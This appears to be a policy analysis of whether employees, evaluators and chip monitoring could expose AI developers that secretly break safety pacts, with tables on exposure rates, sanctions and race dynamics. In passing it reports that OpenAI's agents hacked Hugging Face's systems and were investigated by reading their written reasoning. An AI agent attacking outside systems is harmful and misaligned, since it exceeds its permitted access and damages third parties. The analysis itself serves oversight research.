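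However, the record gives reason for caution about relying on employees. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced it, and Koch writes that the company kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. In both cases the agents had left traces on other people's systems. A forbidden training run on the developer's own computers would leave no such traces, so there would be no victim to discover it.

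### Conviction, money and secrecy

Many employees of AI developers say they worry about the work. By the autumn of 2026, 1,386 people had signed the July letter on pacing, which asked the government to slow everyone down. Wang guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10% of staff at the leading companies, in a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. If she is right, these companies employ roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people, and a randomly chosen team of 50 would almost certainly include at least one signatory. But managers planning a secret run would not choose the team randomly, and signing such a letter is much safer than exposing one's employer.

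Concerned staff can also punish a company by leaving. Wiblin argues that developers fear their employees will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep talented people. This could deter a breach even if nobody told the press, since the company can't hide the work from all the people who do it. But concerned employees who resign early lose the chance to see what happens later, and they leave behind a staff that is, on average, less likely to object. According to Transformer, eight people known for their safety concerns had recently left OpenAI by May 2024.

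The shares Kokotajlo put at risk were worth about 14 times the average reward that False Claims Act whistleblowers could expect, which is far more than most employees could afford to lose. Wealth can make speaking out easier, because people who have already sold valuable shares can live without a salary. Unvested equity, meaning shares that an employee receives only by staying, makes it harder. In a hypothetical example, one engineer owns $5 million of shares and is due another $1 million if she stays, while a newer colleague owns $50,000 and is due $4 million. If both are fired for speaking out, she loses a sixth of her holdings and he loses nearly all of his. But if the disclosure also cuts the share price by 10%, she loses another $500,000 and he loses only another $5,000.

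Most OpenAI staff are employed at will, so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason. Transformer reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's whistleblowing channels ran through its legal team. The same lawyers would have to defend the company against a complaint. The assessors that OpenAI let in in November 2026 offer another, limited route. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee who wants the other parties to the safety commitments to hear about a breach therefore needs documents, which are the most dangerous evidence to share under secrecy rules.

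California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first US state law specifically protecting AI whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act was introduced in May 2025. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect current and former staff and contractors who report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal AI-related law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, but it offers them no reward.

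The speaker of the New York City Council has proposed giving whistleblowers part of any fines or penalties recovered from AI companies, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. An employee who exposed a breach of a shared safety commitment would be rewarded only if the breach also broke a rule that carried a fine or penalty.

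Loyalty may keep employees quiet as much as fear does. When OpenAI's board accused Sam Altman of misleading it and dismissed him as chief executive in November 2023, 95% of the staff signed a letter within days demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. Some may have been protecting their shares or jobs, or following their colleagues. A rival should not assume that 500 employees who learned of a breach would see it as a betrayal, particularly if their leaders told them that the other parties were cheating too.

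### When AI agents do the work

AI agents are beginning to replace some of the people who might witness a breach. In September 2026 Anthropic reported, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that its model Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic had its own models rate the work, so the figures are rough. People still supervised the work, so Claude's 26% share does not imply 26% fewer witnesses.

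The effect could become large if the trend continues. If agents took over most of the work on a secret project and the number of people involved fell from 50 to 10, the chance of exposure would fall from 39% to 10%, assuming each person independently has a 1% chance of speaking out. The remaining 10 would probably be senior staff who had the leadership's trust and a lot of equity, so even 10% may be too high. A developer would no longer have to persuade a large team to keep quiet, or hide the purpose of the work from the people doing it.

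Agents can also leave better evidence than people do. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, researchers investigated by reading the reasoning the agents had written down. An employee with access to such records might be able to prove quickly what would otherwise require testimony from many colleagues. This works only while models' written reasoning is accurate and readable, and the designs that Balesni wanted companies to renounce would make such records less useful.

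## Whether breaking a safety pact would pay

Nobody has measured how quickly insiders expose breaches of AI safety pacts, so anyone estimating whether a developer would gain from a breach has to use the exposure rate for fraud or guess.

### How large the sanction would have to be

The table uses three exposure rates. Two are the earlier estimates for corporate fraud, 0.024 a year for employees alone and 0.19 a year for all detectors together. The third, 2 a year, is an invented figure for a workforce much more willing to speak up. At that rate, an insider would expose a breach after six months on average. Each result is the sanction needed to make a breach unprofitable, as a multiple of the prize, if nobody can punish the developer once the breach has paid off.

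| Time the breach needs | Employees in fraud cases (0.024 a year) | All detectors in fraud cases (0.19 a year) | Much readier insiders (2 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 166 | 21 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 83 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 2 years | 20 | 2.2 | 0.02 |

Doubling the exposure rate has the same effect as doubling the time a breach needs, but the time is easier to guess. The times in the table vary by a factor of eight and the rates by a factor of 83, so most of the uncertainty comes from how readily insiders would speak.

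The chance of punishment after a developer has gained from the breach matters at least as much. If the developer faces a 25% chance of an equally severe sanction later, the multiple for a six-month breach at the employees' rate falls from 83 to 3.8. Faster exposure alone would have the same effect only if employees exposed breaches about 19 times as fast as they expose fraud.

### What a breach could win

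Leads in AI are usually short. The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of how capable models are. GPT-4 led that index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. By June 2026, 17 other models had taken the lead. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none kept it for as long as 100 days.

A company can lead for longer than any one of its models, because its own newer model may take over the lead. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 then led for another 98, so the company led for more than six months. Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error. The index ranks released models, so it would not show a lead held by a model that a developer kept for its own use.

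Current revenue gives a rough idea of what such a lead is worth. By the end of October 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. If a lead raised the revenue of a developer that size by a fifth while it lasted (an invented figure), a seven-week lead would bring in about $2.2 billion extra, and a 194-day lead like OpenAI's would bring in about $8.6 billion extra.

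OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The same assumptions give OpenAI prizes of $1.3 billion and $5.3 billion, although the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently.

A developer's profit from breaking a pact would be lower than the extra revenue. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. But a few weeks' sales may also understate the gain, because a customer won during a short lead could spend far more later. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

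Investors may value being ahead much more highly. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). If a breach made a company of that size 5% more valuable, its owners would gain about $62 billion. The ordinary commercial gain from a breach could therefore range from about $1 billion to $60 billion.

A lead that rivals could never close would be worth far more. A developer might gain one if its models did most of the work of building their successors, so that each improvement made the next one faster. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, Amodei wants to slow down partly because he thinks AI's contribution to AI research has begun to shorten the gap between generations. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's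 code in September. That doesn't show that a lead would become permanent, since rivals have similar tools.

If such a lead did exist, fines would do little to deter a breach. By the earlier calculation, a breach that would make a developer ten times as valuable is profitable unless the chance of exposure is at least 90%. To reach 90% during a six-month breach, the exposure rate would have to be 4.6 a year, about 190 times the rate at which employees exposed fraud. Punishment afterwards would add little deterrence, because the winner might be too powerful to punish.

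### What exposure could cost

The largest fines would probably come from Europe. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $81 billion a year, the maximum would be about $2.4 billion. The Act requires providers of the most powerful models to test them, report serious incidents and keep them secure. But it doesn't cap the size of a training run, so a developer could break a private limit on training without breaking the Act.

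State penalties are tiny by comparison. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with annual revenue of $81 billion takes in $3 million about every 20 minutes.

SB 53 could still be useful because it penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own published safety framework. If the parties to a pact wrote its terms into their frameworks, a secret breach would also violate state law. The fine would be trivial, but the state could investigate, and an employee would have an authority to report to.

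The White House accord adds little. AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* reports that it is only 308 words long and quotes David Robinson, who had recently left a leading role in OpenAI's safety team, as saying it was "no substitute for hard law". The December timetable that CNA reported mentions no penalty for missing the deadlines. The controls due by then are meant to stop models from reaching systems in unexpected ways. They would not stop an executive from approving a forbidden run.

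The US government can also punish a developer informally, by delaying a model's release. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) summarises press reports that the White House told OpenAI in June 2026 not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and that officials approved early access customer by customer. The concern was cyber risk, and OpenAI hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. A seven-week delay to a model developed by breaking a pact could wipe out a typical commercial lead. But the developer could still use the model internally to speed up its research, and officials might not defend a private pact.

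Customers might leave, though many care more about a model's quality than about a promise between its maker and a rival. If a developer with revenue of $81 billion lost 5% of its sales for a year (5% is another invented figure), its revenue would fall by about $4 billion. Losing staff could hurt more. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and took in more than $6.6 million per employee over the previous year. A few hundred resignations could be very expensive, although some of those people may be easier to replace because Claude does a share of the coding.

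Companies that want a promise to be binding usually write damages into a contract. But a court is unlikely to award damages for breaking an illegal agreement, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a good safety reason would probably not make a pact legal if its only purpose is to restrict output.

The remaining deterrent is that the other parties would return to racing. How much this matters to a developer depends on how valuable it thought the pact was. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that even signatories of the July letter disagreed about this. Danny Sawyer of Google signed it although he thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good. A developer whose leaders think the same would lose little if the pact collapsed.

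Suppose a developer would gain a modest $2.2 billion from breaking the pact, and expects to lose $2.4 billion in fines and $4 billion in sales if exposed. The breach becomes unprofitable when the chance of exposure before it pays off reaches about 25%, or 35% without the European fine. If the collapse of the pact would cost the developer another $10 billion, 12% is enough, but for a prize of $60 billion the chance would have to be almost 80%. In fraud cases, the estimated chance of exposure within six months is about 9% for all detectors and 1% for employees alone, so even a small prize may be worth the risk.

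### When the punishment is a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models a race in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. If the winner's system is safe, the winner receives 1 and each loser receives 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to one another. If the system causes a disaster, everyone receives 0.

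Take two teams that know each other's abilities. Let s be the leader's level of precaution, which is also the chance that its system is safe. Let Δ be its advantage in ability, measured so that full precautions cost one unit of ability. The trailing team can win by reducing its own precautions to just below s − Δ, which is therefore what winning is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it receives s(1 − e) on average. The leader stays ahead only if

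s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, so s ≤ Δ/e.

With an advantage of 0.2 and e at 0.5, the leader can take precautions of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Halving the advantage halves the precautions. Leads as short as those on Epoch AI's index would be dangerous in a race like this, though the model is far too simple to predict the size of the risk.

Carrying out the threat to race again after a breach would therefore endanger everyone, which gives the other parties one more reason to forgive the breach.

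Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's abilities, since a team that knows it is slightly behind may take more risks to catch up. An employee's disclosure would therefore be safer if it showed that a developer had broken the rule without showing how powerful its new model was.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield were more optimistic in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They treated safety as a collective action problem, in which each company would be better off if all were careful but may gain by being careless itself. Cooperation is easier when companies trust one another, gain more from cooperating together, lose less from cooperating alone, gain less from cheating, and would all suffer more if they failed to cooperate.

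Insiders mostly affect trust, because a company that expects its rivals' staff to report violations has less reason to fear secret cheating. The parties can also make cheating less attractive, for example by agreeing to share some of the benefits of the next generation of models, so that being first is worth less.

### A single run or a standing duty

Insiders have more time to expose some breaches than others. The table compares three, using the same exposure rates as before and illustrative durations.

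| Breach | Time until it has paid off | Employees (0.024 a year) | All detectors (0.19 a year) | Much readier insiders (2 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped test before release | 6 weeks | 0.3% | 2% | 21% |
| Forbidden training run | 4 months | 0.8% | 6% | 49% |
| Neglected security standard | 3 years | 7% | 43% | 99.8% |

Insiders have the least time to report a breach when the commitment is to test a model before release. Robinson told AP that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks", so a developer might gain a great deal by skipping a few weeks of testing. But the release is public, so outsiders can examine the model afterwards and ask to see the test results, which makes later exposure more likely. The developer also gains only the weeks it saved, unless releasing earlier wins it an important customer or a lasting lead.

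A pause on training is the hardest of the three to protect, because a run that breaks it can stay hidden until the model is ready and may then bring a large reward. Holland & Knight describe another possible design, in which a model that reaches a certain level of ability must pass safety checks before development continues. These checks would give evaluators and staff several chances to notice a breach during a long project, but only if someone measures the model's abilities honestly at each stage.

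Security is more like an ordinary running cost. Suppose a developer saves $200 million a year by ignoring an agreed security standard. At the exposure rate for all detectors, a sanction of about $1.1 billion, less than half the maximum European fine in the earlier example, would make this unprofitable. At the employees' rate alone, the sanction would have to be $8.3 billion. New staff also join over the years, and each may object to something their colleagues had got used to. The main danger is that a thief needs to copy the model's weights only once, and exposing the violation afterwards can't undo the theft.

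### Insiders beside inspections and chip monitoring

Several studies from 2024 and 2025 compare whistleblowers with other ways of checking compliance with an AI agreement. They are mostly about agreements between states, which can watch and imprison their staff in ways that a company can't. The studies' ratings are also expert judgements, not measured detection rates.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective. Both can uncover many kinds of violation and have a long record in other fields. Most of the other methods in the study would first need years of research.

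Inspectors could start counting the chips in data centres immediately, if the owners let them in. Showing that those chips are not being used for a forbidden training run is harder, because a developer could spread the run over many small sites. Limiting how much data can flow in and out of each group of chips is a promising solution. A group of 128 could still run models that answer users' questions, but its connection to other groups would be too slow for it to help train a large model.

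Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, ask for evidence that is reliable and arrives before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. This is the same requirement as exposure before the prize is won. They list whistleblowers among ten methods, but point out that a violator can evade them by keeping the project small and secret or by preventing staff from contacting anyone. They suggest regular in-person interviews as a partial solution.

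Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more cautious. They propose six largely independent layers of checking. Three rely on security features inside chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. They consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but call their effectiveness "unclear" because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices.

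The contributor lists name 287 people for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. They probably leave out many people who might notice a violation, such as data-centre staff. But far fewer people may know that a particular training run breaks a rule.

Harack and colleagues conclude that outside observation is of limited use for checking compliance with rules on computation, because states can't reliably see what others are computing. They recommend combining several imperfect tools, with the cooperation of whoever is being checked. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, combines whistleblowers with chip monitoring, intelligence work and challenge inspections, which a party can demand when it suspects a violation. The draft's notes suggest that people working on a secret project may speak up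 because they fear the technology.

None of these studies proposes relying on whistleblowers alone. Whistleblowing is attractive mainly because it could start now, while much of the technology is unfinished.

### How separate checks combine

Independent checks combine in the same way as independent witnesses. With chances of detection p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃).

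Suppose that within six months employees would expose 5% of breaches, embedded evaluators 30% and chip monitoring 40%. Together they would expose 60%, so a sanction only about two thirds as large as the prize would be enough to deter a breach. Evaluators and chip monitoring alone would expose 58%, so employees seem to add very little.

But an employee can also tell the evaluators where to look. If such hints raised their chance of finding a breach from 30% to 50%, the total chance of detection would rise to about 72%. In this example, employees contribute much more by helping others find a breach than by exposing it themselves. Employees can also help protect chips and monitoring devices from tampering. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator would need engineers to do the tampering, and any of them might talk.

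The checks may also fail together. A developer that hides a breach carefully may fool the evaluators, the monitors and most of its own staff. Suppose half of all breaches are hidden so well that every check fails, and each check is twice as likely as before to expose a breach in the other half. Each check's average chance of success is unchanged, but together the checks now expose only 46% of breaches. Another check helps most when it depends on different people and different information. An evaluator and an auditor who see only the documents that managers choose to show them will miss the same things.

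### Which measures would help most

The next table shows how large a sanction would have to be to deter a breach under different measures, again assuming the breach takes six months. The first row assumes that only employees might expose it, at the rate found for fraud. The effects of rewards and job protection come from the studies described earlier, which cover other kinds of misconduct. The last three rows use invented chances of exposure.

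| Measure | Sanction needed, as a multiple of the prize |
|---|---|
| Employees alone | 83 |
| An increase in an existing reward (6.9% more exposure) | 77 |
| Complete protection from job loss (36.9% more) | 60 |
| A new reward, if it worked as well as the healthcare gap suggests (2.9 times as much) | 28 |
| A 25% chance of full punishment after the breach has paid off | 3.8 |
| Embedded evaluators who find 30% of breaches within six months | 2.2 |
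| The evaluators and the later punishment together | 1.4 |

Rewards encourage employees to report wrongdoing, but so few report it without them that even tripling the rate leaves a six-month breach attractive. Much larger rewards might do more. Wasil and colleagues cite a case in which three whistleblowers received $83 million after the bank Merrill Lynch paid $415 million for misusing customers' money. However, a voluntary pact imposes no fines that could be used to pay such rewards.

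Each party to the pact could leave a large deposit with a trustee. A party that broke the pact would lose its deposit, and the employee who exposed it would receive a share. This would increase both the penalty for a breach and the chance of exposure. The arrangement would be legally safer for a pact on testing or security than for one that limits output. Baker and colleagues recommend paying employees only when someone can independently confirm the accusation, which would discourage false claims.

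Protected channels could have a larger effect than job protection alone, though nobody has measured this for AI developers. Baker and colleagues suggest that a company regularly send all relevant staff to private meetings in a building that the verifier controls. If every visit lasted the same time, managers couldn't tell who had reported something. Employees could also check what the company had told its partners, so those who knew about a training run could find out that the company hadn't declared it. And an employee asked directly in private wouldn't have to raise the matter unprompted.

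Embedded evaluators can raise the exposure rate even if no employee comes forward. Holland & Knight note that developers can admit them without coordinating with competitors, which avoids the main antitrust problem. But the 30% in the table is a guess. Evaluators who depend on developers for access or future jobs may be less willing to accuse them. Hashim worries that AI companies are already hiring many of the outside experts best able to criticise them.

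Some cheap measures would make later punishment more likely. Developers could agree to store logs of their computing for several years in a form they can't alter, and employees could keep their right to speak to evaluators after they leave. Someone who waits to report a violation until they have sold their shares or found another job could still provide proof. These measures wouldn't deter a developer that expects to be beyond punishment by the time the violation is reported.

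Waiting periods make a breach take longer only if the developer observes them, and a company that is already hiding a training run can ignore a 14-day wait too. Controlling something the developer can't do without, such as a large number of well-connected chips, would help more. If a limit on connections between chips made the secret run take a year instead of six months, insiders would have twice as long to expose it.

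### How much insiders could be relied on

The case for relying on insiders is stronger than it looks from the fraud figures. In the example with the $2.2 billion prize, a 25% chance of exposure was enough to make the breach unprofitable. If all 287 people credited on GPT-4 knew about such a breach and decided independently, each would need only about a 0.1% chance of exposing it within six months. That seems achievable, because many people in this workforce say publicly that the technology could be disastrous, while an accountant who finds a false entry rarely thinks that lives depend on reporting it.

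Insiders can also prevent breaches without exposing many of them. Berger and Lee's results suggested that rewards for whistleblowers prevent about four times as many accounting frauds as employees expose. An AI executive who has watched staff resign, sign letters and talk to reporters may overestimate the risk of a leak and decide against a breach.

But a developer would tell far fewer than 287 people. If only ten knew that the run broke the pact, each would need an almost 3% chance of speaking out to deter the developer, or about 21% if the prize would make the company ten times as valuable. The developer would also pick those ten for their loyalty, and a signature on the July letter is weak evidence of how they would behave. According to The Decoder, the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, who are among the people a developer might need for a secret run.

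The argument against relying on insiders is therefore strongest for the most serious breach, a short, secret effort to gain an irreversible lead. A developer has the most reason to choose its accomplices carefully when it has the most to gain. It may also need fewer of them as AI agents take over the work. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to train those agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer might remove this training, but it would need people to do so, and they could become witnesses too.
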